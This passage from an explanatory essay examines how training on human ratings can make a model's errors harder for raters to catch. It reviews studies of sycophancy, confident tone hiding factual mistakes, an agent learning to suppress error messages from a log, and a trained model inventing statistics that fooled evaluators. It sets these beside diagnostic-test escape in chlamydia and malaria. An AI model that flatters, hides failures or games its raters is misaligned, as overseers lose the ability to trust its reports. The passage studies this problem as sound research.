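Endorsing answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the endorsement is outrageous. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative because raters' strong rejection of the outrageous endorsement outweighs their mild preference for the wrong answer in the other pairs. Light training would therefore reduce sycophancy.

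Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

#### The experiments

To find out how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored every answer. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three models and slightly higher when the user challenged the reply.

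The researchers produced the two sets of answers by telling the model to support the user in one and to put accuracy first in the other. The sets may therefore differ in tone as well as content, and some of the measured preference may be for an encouraging style. On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the reward did not favor agreement.

The researchers next split the prompts by whether the reward model had scored agreement or correction higher, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction, but the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the result mainly shows that its scoring pattern carries over from one model's answers to another's. The researchers also compared a model before and after RLHF and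 found it more sycophantic afterward. That comparison involves actual training, but only one pair of models.

These experiments measure how often a model endorses a false belief. They support the mechanism behind a rising miss rate but, unlike the study by Wen and colleagues, do not measure how often raters miss the model's errors.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest deduction that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level, and prove that it otherwise changes the result of RLHF as little as possible. The remedy requires a reliable way to detect such answers during training, but the researchers warn that any practical detector will make mistakes and that training against it risks exploiting those mistakes. Hidden errors in general are harder to handle,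 because a detector would have to recognize errors that raters miss.

### How far real training departs from the ideal

The miss rate calculation assumed that the reward equals approval, but the reward learned from comparisons is on a log-odds scale. This changes the numbers but not the direction. If the reward is any increasing function of approval, the miss rate rises with β at a rate equal to the covariance of approval and reward among errors, which is still never negative. If the reward in the first example is the log-odds of approval and β is 1, errors fall to 3.4% of outputs and undetected errors to 2.8%, so the miss rate is 82%. Hidden errors also become rarer, at 3.1% of outputs, because the gap between 90% and 95% approval is wider on this scale. The values of β in the examples are therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, and β = 5 is not meant to be typical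 of commercial models.

A reward model can also mispredict raters' judgments. If it gave high scores to errors that people easily see, training could make those errors more common, and the miss rate could fall even as the model got worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which traces a rater's bias through the same formula, concludes that the size of the effect in actual RLHF systems still has to be measured.

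The second assumption was that raters never change. Because of the prevalence effect, real raters may get worse as errors become scarce, and the miss rate would then rise further than the formula predicts. Raters may also get better, for example if a developer discovers a blind spot, trains them to recognize it and collects new ratings. They can then catch errors they used to miss, and further training of the model will remove those errors. The formula describes what happens between such corrections.

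The ideal model can also adjust its answers to each prompt separately, which a real one cannot. Training changes internal settings that affect all prompts, so a habit rewarded on one prompt can spread to others. This may explain why training collapsed when Egashira and colleagues rewarded every wrong answer that fitted the pattern. Those answers received no more reward than correct ones, so the formula predicts that they would never become more common relative to correct ones. But on questions the model could seldom answer correctly, the pattern was the easiest way to get a reward, and the model could have carried the habit over to questions it would otherwise have got right.

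Real training does not always turn out worse than the formula predicts, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) rewarded small models for writing programs that passed a standard set of about three tests per task. These tests let some wrong programs through, the same ones every time. Zhang also trained the same models with a stricter set of about 105 tests per task. Over 400 training steps, rewarded wrong programs became no more common in two model families and rarer in the third. The models trained on the weak tests did about as well on new tasks as those trained on the stricter set, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points in the main family.

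Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs in the main family that had passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. About 48% were genuinely wrong, so training with the weak tests was rewarding real bugs. The base models had already produced the same wrong outputs before any training, which fits a process that selects among existing errors rather than creating new ones. The lack of growth relative to correct programs also fits the formula, because a wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one. Zhang limits the conclusion to short tasks, 400 steps and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It also concerns fixed tests, which score all passing programs equally, whereas human raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

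## Which rater errors training can exploit

The third premise of the argument about RLHF is that raters repeatedly miss some kinds of error. A miss rate cannot show whether they do, because it counts random and repeated misses together. Two raters who start with the same miss rate can therefore miss very different shares of errors once a model is trained on their approval.

### Two raters with the same miss rate

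Suppose rater A has an 18% chance of missing each error, whatever its kind. Rater B always misses one kind of error, which makes up 18% of the base model's errors, and catches all the others. Both approve every correct answer, and 60% of the base model's answers are correct. The table shows the reweighting formula's results for a model trained on each rater's approval at β = 5.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
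|---|---|---|
| Miss rate before training | 18% | 18% |
| Miss rate after training | 18% | 97% |
| Undetected errors before training, as a share of all outputs | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Undetected errors after training | 0.2% | 10.7% |
| Undetected errors estimated at the old 18% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

Rater A gives every error the same average approval, so training makes all errors rarer by the same proportion and the miss rate doesn't change. Rater B approves blind-spot errors as often as correct answers, so both become more common while the visible errors almost disappear. The old miss rate still gives the right estimate for A, but its estimate for B is too low by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

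A developer could tell A and B apart by having each judge the same errors twice. The share passed both times would be about 3% for A and 18% for B.

Real raters fall between A and B. Suppose they pass one kind of error 40% of the time and another kind 10% of the time. Nobody can predict whether a particular rater will pass a particular error, but over thousands of ratings the first kind reliably earns more approval. At β = 5, training multiplies its odds relative to the second kind by about 4.5. The third premise therefore holds as long as raters pass some kinds of error consistently more often than others, even if they sometimes catch every kind.

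### Errors that fool most raters

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF, developed with DeepMind, in which people compared pairs of video clips. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters could not judge depth well enough from the video to see the difference, and the same pose could fool them repeatedly. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

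In text, a confident tone can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound authoritative in some outputs and unsure in others, and did not show these instructions to the crowdworkers who rated the outputs. The crowdworkers marked outputs that contained factual errors, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

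| Style of output | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers | Implied miss rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The study gives overall rates but doesn't compare the two groups' verdicts on each output, so the last column assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. If some were false alarms, the crowdworkers missed more errors than the column shows. The researchers' rates are rough because their 300 outputs were spread across five styles (the other two varied how complex the language was).

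Whether these crowdworkers caught an error depended more on its tone than on its subject. A model trained on their approval could therefore get more of its errors past them by stating the same falsehoods more confidently. Raters also gave assertive answers higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may just tend to sound assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

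Explanations might hide errors too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) split 125 high school graduates evenly among five conditions. Each person saw eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to check on their own. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

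| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Answer with the AI's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Answer with a summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Answer with an argument that it was right | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, or about four judgments out of roughly 100 in each condition. The lower figure for two-sided arguments could also be partly due to chance. The figures show more clearly that people who couldn't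 check the answers accepted about half of the wrong ones, whatever they were shown.

Whether people found the reasoning helpful made a much larger difference. After each judgment, participants who saw the full reasoning said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published rates imply that they accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the reasoning helpful and about 22% when they didn't. Part of this gap may exist because people who have just accepted an answer judge its reasoning more kindly. The study also doesn't report whether the same pieces of reasoning convinced most people. If they did, training could make a model produce more reasoning of that kind, but there would be much less to exploit if each piece convinced a different few.

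### When raters cannot see what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes two reasons a rater may misjudge an AI's behavior. The rater may see only part of what the AI did, or may see all of it but lack the competence to judge it, as with a difficult mathematical proof. More expertise helps with the proof, but the people who judged the robot hand would have done better with a second camera, because expertise can't reveal what the first one left out.

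Missing information matters more as AI systems take actions on computers, because much of what they do never appears on the user's screen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in this situation. They assume a rater who wants the right things and forms beliefs about what happened from whatever is visible. The rater then tends to prefer whichever behavior seems better on average, given those beliefs. RLHF trains the model to do what looks best to this rater. Compared with a model that actually does best, the result can go wrong in two ways:

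- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the model's results by more on average, and the results look better.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the results by less on average, but the results are actually worse, because the model gives something up to make its good work visible.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally or suppress its error messages. With invented numbers, suppose the installation works half the time. Success earns 10 points, a failure with a visible error loses 5, and a hidden failure loses 7 because the user won't know to fix it. Installing normally then averages 2.5 points, and hiding errors averages 1.5.

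The log reports a success whether or not the agent hides errors. If the log shows nothing, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or skipped the installation, which would be worth 0. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20% values that blank log at −1.4 points. Hiding errors then looks worth 4.3 points on average, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors stops raising the agent's score only when the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/7, or about 71%. In simulations of their own version of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched behavior exactly where their theory predicted.

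A rater who knew that the agent always hid its errors would value a log that reports no errors at −7 points, and so would not overrate hiding. But training keeps changing the agent's behavior, so the rater would have to keep adjusting how suspicious to be of such logs.

Another example from the same paper shows overjustification. A successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious rater who sees no message assumes the agent skipped the installation. The agent learns to switch on a long, detailed log, even though the rater would rather not have it.

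Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the model that looks best isn't among the truly best and the truly best model doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. How good a model looks, minus how good it is, equals the rater's average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference is larger for the model that looks best than for the one that is best, so the model that looks best must have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. When answers are either right or wrong and raters either approve or reject them, average overestimation is the share of all outputs that are undetected errors.

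Hidden events and blind spots have much the same effect on training because both let the same kind of error pass repeatedly, but they need different remedies. A developer can teach raters about a blind spot, but a rater who sees only a log that doesn't show the error needs a better log. Lang and Forré also suggest treating each rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If a rater approved the robot hand because it seemed to be grasping the ball, the system should learn that grasping is good. This requires knowing what raters believe. Even then, some questions can't be settled from ratings, because some differences never affect what raters see. In four toy tests by Lang and colleagues, accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best behavior in three, but in the fourth the agent kept hiding errors.

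### Whether more raters help

Pooling the verdicts of several raters works well against slips. If each of five raters independently has an 18% chance of passing an error, a majority passes it only 4% of the time. But an error that fools each rater 60% of the time gets past a majority 68% of the time, so voting makes a shared weakness slightly worse. Pooling also helps against blind spots that differ from person to person, because the other raters can outvote whoever is fooled.

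The evidence suggests that raters share some weaknesses. Hosking and colleagues had about four crowdworkers check each output and used the most common verdict, but the crowd missed most of the factual errors in confident answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes people labeling images that might show blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. In one set of pooled labels, the crowd systematically underestimated how likely the images were to show blast cells. Recalibrating the pooled labels lowered the miss rate in at least one condition. Such recalibration is possible when someone knows the right answer for enough of the images.

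Raters might also make the same errors because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers raters under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, who might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in this state, and the strain raises their chance of preferring such an answer by 15 percentage points. Such answers are then preferred 3 percentage points more often overall, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

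Shared conditions also reduce how much each additional rater contributes. If N raters work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation between ratings within a group, they provide as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about 48. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't move it in any direction. All of these numbers are illustrations. The paper offers a framework for auditing preference data, and notes that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

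Replacing human raters with AI raters may not make rating errors more independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because models can share weights, data and training. Five copies of one model could therefore be a poor substitute for five human raters.

### Whether random mistakes are harmless

One could object that a noisy rater does no lasting harm, because noise slows learning without biasing it. On this view, if most misses are slips, training on ratings should still lead to correct answers. Rater A fits this view, as does Rad and colleagues' reassuring conclusion.

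An experiment on reward models mostly supports the objection. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped the winner and loser in a random share of a public set of human comparisons. It took about 16% swapped labels to halve the average gap between a small reward model's scores for winning and losing answers, and about 33% for a larger model. In the reweighting formula, halving every reward gap is the same as halving β, so a developer can compensate by training harder.

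Noise does more harm when it falls on close calls. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30% with the clearest winners left most of the signal intact. People presumably make more mistakes on close calls, so evenly spread noise probably understates the harm from real raters' mistakes. Raters may also not notice their mistakes. In a separate test with 50 people, Wu sometimes showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. Participants noticed only 9% of these switches.

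Noise can also let other biases affect the reward. With half of the labels swapped, the comparisons contained no information about quality, but the reward models still tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. Training on such a reward would favor long answers even though no rater had asked for them.

The objection also applies to some mistakes that aren't random. According to *Checking the Checkers*, systematic errors behave much like noise if the model can't turn them into reward. But repeatedly rejecting good answers can still steer a model. In one experiment the review describes, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

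## Infections that spread because a diagnostic test missed them

Repeated misses can also make errors more common outside AI, as some well-documented medical cases show. If a test misses one strain of an infection, the people who carry it go untreated and keep infecting others. Sweden is an unusually good example because some counties used tests that missed a new strain of chlamydia while others used a test that detected it. The effect doesn't require an intent to deceive, since bacteria have no intentions.

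### The Swedish chlamydia variant

Chlamydia is a sexually transmitted bacterial infection that often causes no symptoms, so many people learn they have it only from a test. Laboratories test for the bacterium by checking for a particular stretch of its DNA. In 2006, Swedish researchers discovered a variant that had lost 377 base pairs, or letters, of DNA. The missing piece contained the stretch that Abbott's and Roche's tests targeted. A Becton Dickinson test targeted a different stretch, so it still worked.

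In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) compared counties that used the different tests. They counted positive results only from the first half of each year, because some counties changed their tests in late 2006. They then measured how common the variant was in 12 counties, using additional tests that could detect it.

| Test used in the county | Positive tests, 2004 | Positive tests, 2005 | Positive tests, 2006 | Variant's share of cases, late 2006 to early 2007 |
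|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 20–64% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7–19% |

Chlamydia was probably becoming more common in the counties whose tests missed the variant, even though the share of people testing positive there fell from 7.8% in 2004 to 6.7%. If the variant caused only 20% of infections, the lowest share measured in any of these counties, then about 8.4% of the people tested were infected. This estimate is rough because the variant's share was measured in only eight of the 14 counties, and some months later. A larger share would make the estimate higher.

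Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 chlamydia cases went undetected in 2006. Doctors reported 32,555 cases that year, so the tests missed roughly one in five. After laboratories changed their tests, reported cases rose to 47,099 in 2007, according to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, a study of patients at a Stockholm clinic.

The Abbott and Roche tests detected ordinary chlamydia as well as before, and they had never detected the variant. Their overall miss rate rose because the mix of infections changed. In the county of Dalarna, where the variant made up 64% of cases, such a test would have missed at least 64% of infections. The number of hard-to-detect cases in Sweden grew from few or none to thousands a year. Depletion could also raise a miss rate this far, but it would leave that number unchanged.

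### Whether missed diagnoses explain the spread

The comparison between counties is strong evidence that missed diagnoses helped the variant spread. People presumably also carried the variant into counties whose tests could detect it, which would make the difference between the two groups of counties smaller than the tests' full effect.

Herrmann and colleagues thought the variant's share of cases in Dalarna might be too high for missed diagnoses alone to explain, and called for research into whether it had some other advantage over ordinary chlamydia. The variant may also have reached people who change partners often. In four counties that could detect it, the variant made up 19% of cases at youth clinics but 9% at gynecology clinics.

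A later review, *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011), reports that the variant did no better than ordinary chlamydia in the laboratory. It attributes the variant's rapid spread to failed diagnosis and to its arrival in a group with high transmission.

After the tests changed, the variant's share of cases fell from 56% in 2007 to 6.5% in 2015 in two counties that had used Roche's test, and from 19% to 5.2% in two counties that had used Becton Dickinson's. This fits the idea that missed diagnoses had sustained the variant, but better tests don't fully explain the fall. If the two strains were otherwise equal, removing the variant's advantage would stop its share from rising but wouldn't lower it. Perhaps many people who had carried it untreated for a long time were diagnosed, or perhaps it had a small disadvantage that laboratory experiments didn't detect.

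### A smaller blind spot in Finland

In Finland in 2019, a test called Aptima Combo 2 was also found to miss chlamydia infections, probably because a single letter of the bacterium's genetic code had changed. Rantakokko-Jalava, Hokynar and colleagues (2019) describe the discovery in *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*. A patient in Turku tested negative, but a broader test on a sample from the same day was clearly positive. The laboratory began rechecking samples with a test that had a different target and found 6–10% more positives.

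In Sweden, an unexpected 25% fall in cases in one county had led to the discovery. Finnish laboratories also monitored the share of positive tests, but it had not fallen. Without the second test, they might not have noticed the variant until it had spread much further.

The manufacturer later added a second target to the test. In *Sensitivity, specificity, inclusivity and exclusivity of the updated Aptima Combo 2 assay*, Unemo, Hansen and colleagues (2020) report that the new version detected all 170 samples of the Finnish variant and three similar ones.

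Variants that a test misses don't always become common. Roy, Beirnes and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance for Chlamydia trachomatis variants escaping detection with the Aptima Combo 2*, looked for them in Canada between 2019 and 2021, before the new version of the test was available there. They estimated that such variants made up less than 0.01% of cases and found no sign of the Finnish variant. They may have missed some, because they examined only samples with borderline readings.

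### Malaria parasites without the protein that tests detect

Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect HRP2, a protein made by *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes most malaria deaths. Some parasites have lost the gene for HRP2. The test sometimes reacts to a similar protein, HRP3, so it is most likely to miss parasites that lack the genes for both proteins. Where treatment depends on a positive test, people who carry such parasites may go untreated and pass the parasites on.

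*Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* reports that 21 of 26 malaria patients examined at one Eritrean hospital in 2016, and 10 of 24 at another, carried parasites without the HRP2 gene. That year, Eritrea stopped using tests that relied on HRP2.

Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021) conducted a much larger study, *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*. They gave two rapid tests to each of 12,572 people with malaria symptoms. Both tests target HRP2, and one also targets another of the parasite's proteins. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for this parasite, 361 tested positive only for the other protein. The researchers examined parasites from 176 of these people and found that 128 lacked the HRP2 gene. They estimated that tests relying on HRP2 would miss 9.7% of infections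 because of the missing gene. The estimate was 14.9% in the region of Tigray but only 1.1% in Gambella, so the average would not have predicted the rate well in either region.

The parasites' DNA suggests that losing the HRP2 gene recently gave them a strong advantage. Parasites without the gene had nearly identical DNA around the gap, as if they had all descended from one recent ancestor, while parasites with the gene varied much more. Feleke and colleagues think testing and treatment probably drove the spread of parasites without HRP2, in a population where many had already lost the HRP3 gene for other reasons.

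However, these parasites existed before the tests were in wide use. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 74 samples from that earlier period. Two lacked both genes, and another 21 lacked only the HRP3 gene. Similarly, the base models in Zhang's programming experiment already made the errors that weak tests later rewarded.

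#### Evidence against a simple story

Parasites can also lose these genes and spread for reasons unrelated to tests. In *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025) note that parasites without the genes emerged in parts of Peru that had never relied on HRP2 tests. Nobody knows what advantage they had there.

Widespread testing doesn't always make such parasites common quickly. Kenya introduced HRP2 tests nationwide in 2012. Kivecu, Mobegi and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions*, found that only one of 224 parasite samples collected there between 2013 and 2017 lacked the HRP2 gene. The test still missed 21 of 195 infections that another test detected, a miss rate of about 11%. But 20 of those 21 samples had both the HRP2 and HRP3 genes, so the misses probably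 had other causes, such as low numbers of parasites in the blood. A parasite missed for that reason doesn't pass on a tendency to be missed. The miss rate varied between 5% and 16% from 2013 to 2016, without a consistent trend.

Watson and colleagues modeled where malaria parasites without the HRP2 gene would spread. They assumed that countries used only HRP2 tests and that these tests already missed 1% of malaria cases because the gene was missing. In 73 of 106 countries, the model predicted that this share would reach 5% in at least one region within 20 years. The World Health Organization recommends changing tests at that level. In the model, the parasites spread most slowly where malaria was most common, because people there were more likely to also carry ordinary parasites, and so to test positive and get treated. The predictions are uncertain, and they place Kenya at high risk despite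 the low numbers of parasites without the gene in its older samples.

Some evidence suggests that these parasites become less common when a country changes its tests. In *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*, Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report that 9.4% of samples from Eritrea in 2019 lacked the HRP2 gene. That is far below the 2016 figures, but they obtained no new samples from the two hospitals studied then. In one zone with earlier data, the share fell from 10.8% in 2013–2014 to 6.4% in 2019. They warn that differences in sampling and laboratory methods could also explain the decline.

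### Three conditions for selection by a test

A test can make the cases it misses more common if three conditions hold:

- **Variation in detectability:** the test misses some kinds of case more often than others.
- **Survival that depends on the test:** a case that the test misses is more likely to remain in the population that produces later cases.
- **Inheritance:** later cases resemble the ones they came from in how easily the test detects them.

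A small calculation shows how these conditions work together. Suppose that testing and treatment prevent a share q of the new infections that an ordinary strain would cause, but none of those from a variant that the test misses. If the strains are otherwise equal, the odds of an infection being the variant rather than the ordinary strain grow by the same factor in each round of transmission. After t rounds, they are

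$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{1}{1-q}\right)^{t}$$

If q is 20%, a variant that starts at 1% of infections makes up half of them after about 21 rounds. Its odds grow exponentially, as in the reweighting formula for RLHF, with the number of rounds in place of β. A disadvantage in transmission can cancel this growth. Watson and colleagues estimated that parasites without the HRP2 gene contribute 96.4% as much to new infections as ordinary ones, so in this simple calculation they would spread only if q were above 3.6%.

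Scratches on factory parts meet only the first condition. A scratched part leaves the production line whether inspectors pass or reject it, and a faint scratch that reaches a customer doesn't cause faint scratches on the next batch.

All three conditions hold in some form for a model trained on ratings. Raters catch some kinds of error more often than others, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Inheritance is looser than in bacteria because an approved error affects later answers only through the model's parameters. A general habit, such as sounding confident, probably carries over to other prompts more easily than a mistake about one date. Best-of-N selection involves no inheritance because it leaves the model unchanged.

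Training also differs from an epidemic because hidden errors compete with correct answers as well as with other errors, whereas a strain that a test misses competes only with other harmful strains. We therefore can't use the Swedish figures to predict how common hidden errors will become in a trained model.

### Melamine in milk

A factory's miss rate can also become unstable if a supplier responds to its tests. Dairies have often estimated the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, because most of the nitrogen in ordinary milk comes from protein. Some suppliers in China watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical that is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight. A gram of melamine raises the protein reading about as much as four grams of milk protein. In 2008, infant formula made from such milk sickened about 300,000 children, and at least six died.

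The nitrogen test still worked on milk that was naturally low in protein. A dairy could have measured its miss rate on such milk, found it low, and still accepted watered milk with added melamine. The earlier premise about factories was that subtle defects don't become more common because inspectors pass them. That premise fails here because the supplier profits from any milk that passes, whether or not it is good.

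The suppliers also didn't have to wait for a chance mutation, because someone who knew that the test measured nitrogen could work out what to add, and others could copy the method. Testing for melamine catches only melamine, so a supplier could switch to another nitrogen-rich chemical. A test that measures protein itself would make that switch useless.

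## Evidence from models trained on human ratings

The fourth premise of the argument about RLHF is that a model can produce the kinds of error that raters tend to miss. If it can, and the other premises hold, people should miss a larger share of its errors after training. A direct test would have people judge outputs from before and after training, then compare their verdicts with ground truth. Most of the evidence is weaker. Some researchers counted a model's errors before and after training without measuring how many of them people caught. Other evidence shows only that people preferred the trained model, which would also happen if it had simply improved.

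### Human verdicts before and after training

Wen and colleagues made the direct comparison on two tasks. In the reading task, the model read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

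The researchers trained small models of about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier experiment, and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own questions. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

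Human evaluators then judged the outputs. On the reading task, 35 evaluators had the passage but only three minutes per question, not enough time to read it all. On the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

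| | Reading, reward from earlier verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Miss rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Miss rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
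| Errors missed per 100 caught, before | 69 | 88 | 42 |
| Errors missed per 100 caught, after | 187 | 236 | 92 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two rows follow from the miss rates. A developer who kept using the old miss rate for programs would expect 42 missed errors for every 100 caught, but the actual number was 92.

Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This excludes the simplest form of depletion, because questions that the model learned to answer correctly were left out of the comparison. The rates rose because training replaced wrong outputs with other wrong outputs that evaluators found more convincing. The rates are based on roughly 100 questions per task, so each has a standard error of about 5 points, much less than the rises of 18 to 24 points.

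The published figures also give a rough idea of how undetected errors changed as a share of all outputs. Write E for the share of verdicts that are wrong, A for the share of outputs that evaluators approve and C for the share that are correct. Wrong verdicts are either undetected errors or false alarms, so E is the sum of the two. A − C is the difference between them, because approval exceeds correctness by the errors that pass and falls short by the correct outputs that evaluators reject. The share of undetected errors is therefore

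$$U = \frac{E + A - C}{2}$$

Assuming correctness did not change, undetected errors on the reading task rose by about 11 percentage points with the reward from earlier verdicts and 8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. In programming, they rose by about 14 points. In the last two cases, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the reward from earlier verdicts, evaluators approved correct outputs less often than before.

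The evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming evidence is the weakest of the three by this measure, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

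As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on ground truth instead of approval. Correctness then rose, and the miss rate rose much less. This suggests that most of the rise in the miss rate under approval training came from rewarding what looked right. On the reading task, though, part of the difference may come from how "unsure" answers were counted. Training on ground truth did not improve the model's arguments, so evaluators often answered "unsure", which the researchers treated as a rejection.

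Training for correctness can also make outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model at OpenAI only for reaching the right answer to grade-school math problems. Its solutions became more accurate, but people with limited time found them harder to judge. A rising miss rate is therefore not enough by itself to prove that a model has learned to exploit its raters.

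### How the errors changed

Before training, the reading model often invented evidence that had little to do with its answer, and it sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. After training on human approval, it still invented evidence, but the evidence looked relevant. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for accepting a wrong answer. Its arguments also became more consistent, and its mistakes about cause and effect became harder to spot. So the model already made the kinds of errors that could fool people, and training favored the more convincing versions.

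In programming, evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, for example by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, but after training they could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator usually wrote.

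One pair of programs shows how much apparent and actual correctness could differ. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the evaluator tried. Wen and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so they illustrate the change but don't show how common each kind of error was. There is stronger evidence for the loss of readability, which the researchers measured across the incorrect programs.

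The researchers also tried to detect the trained model's wrong programs from its internal activity. The same kind of detector had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on this model.

### What the reading model and its reward could not see

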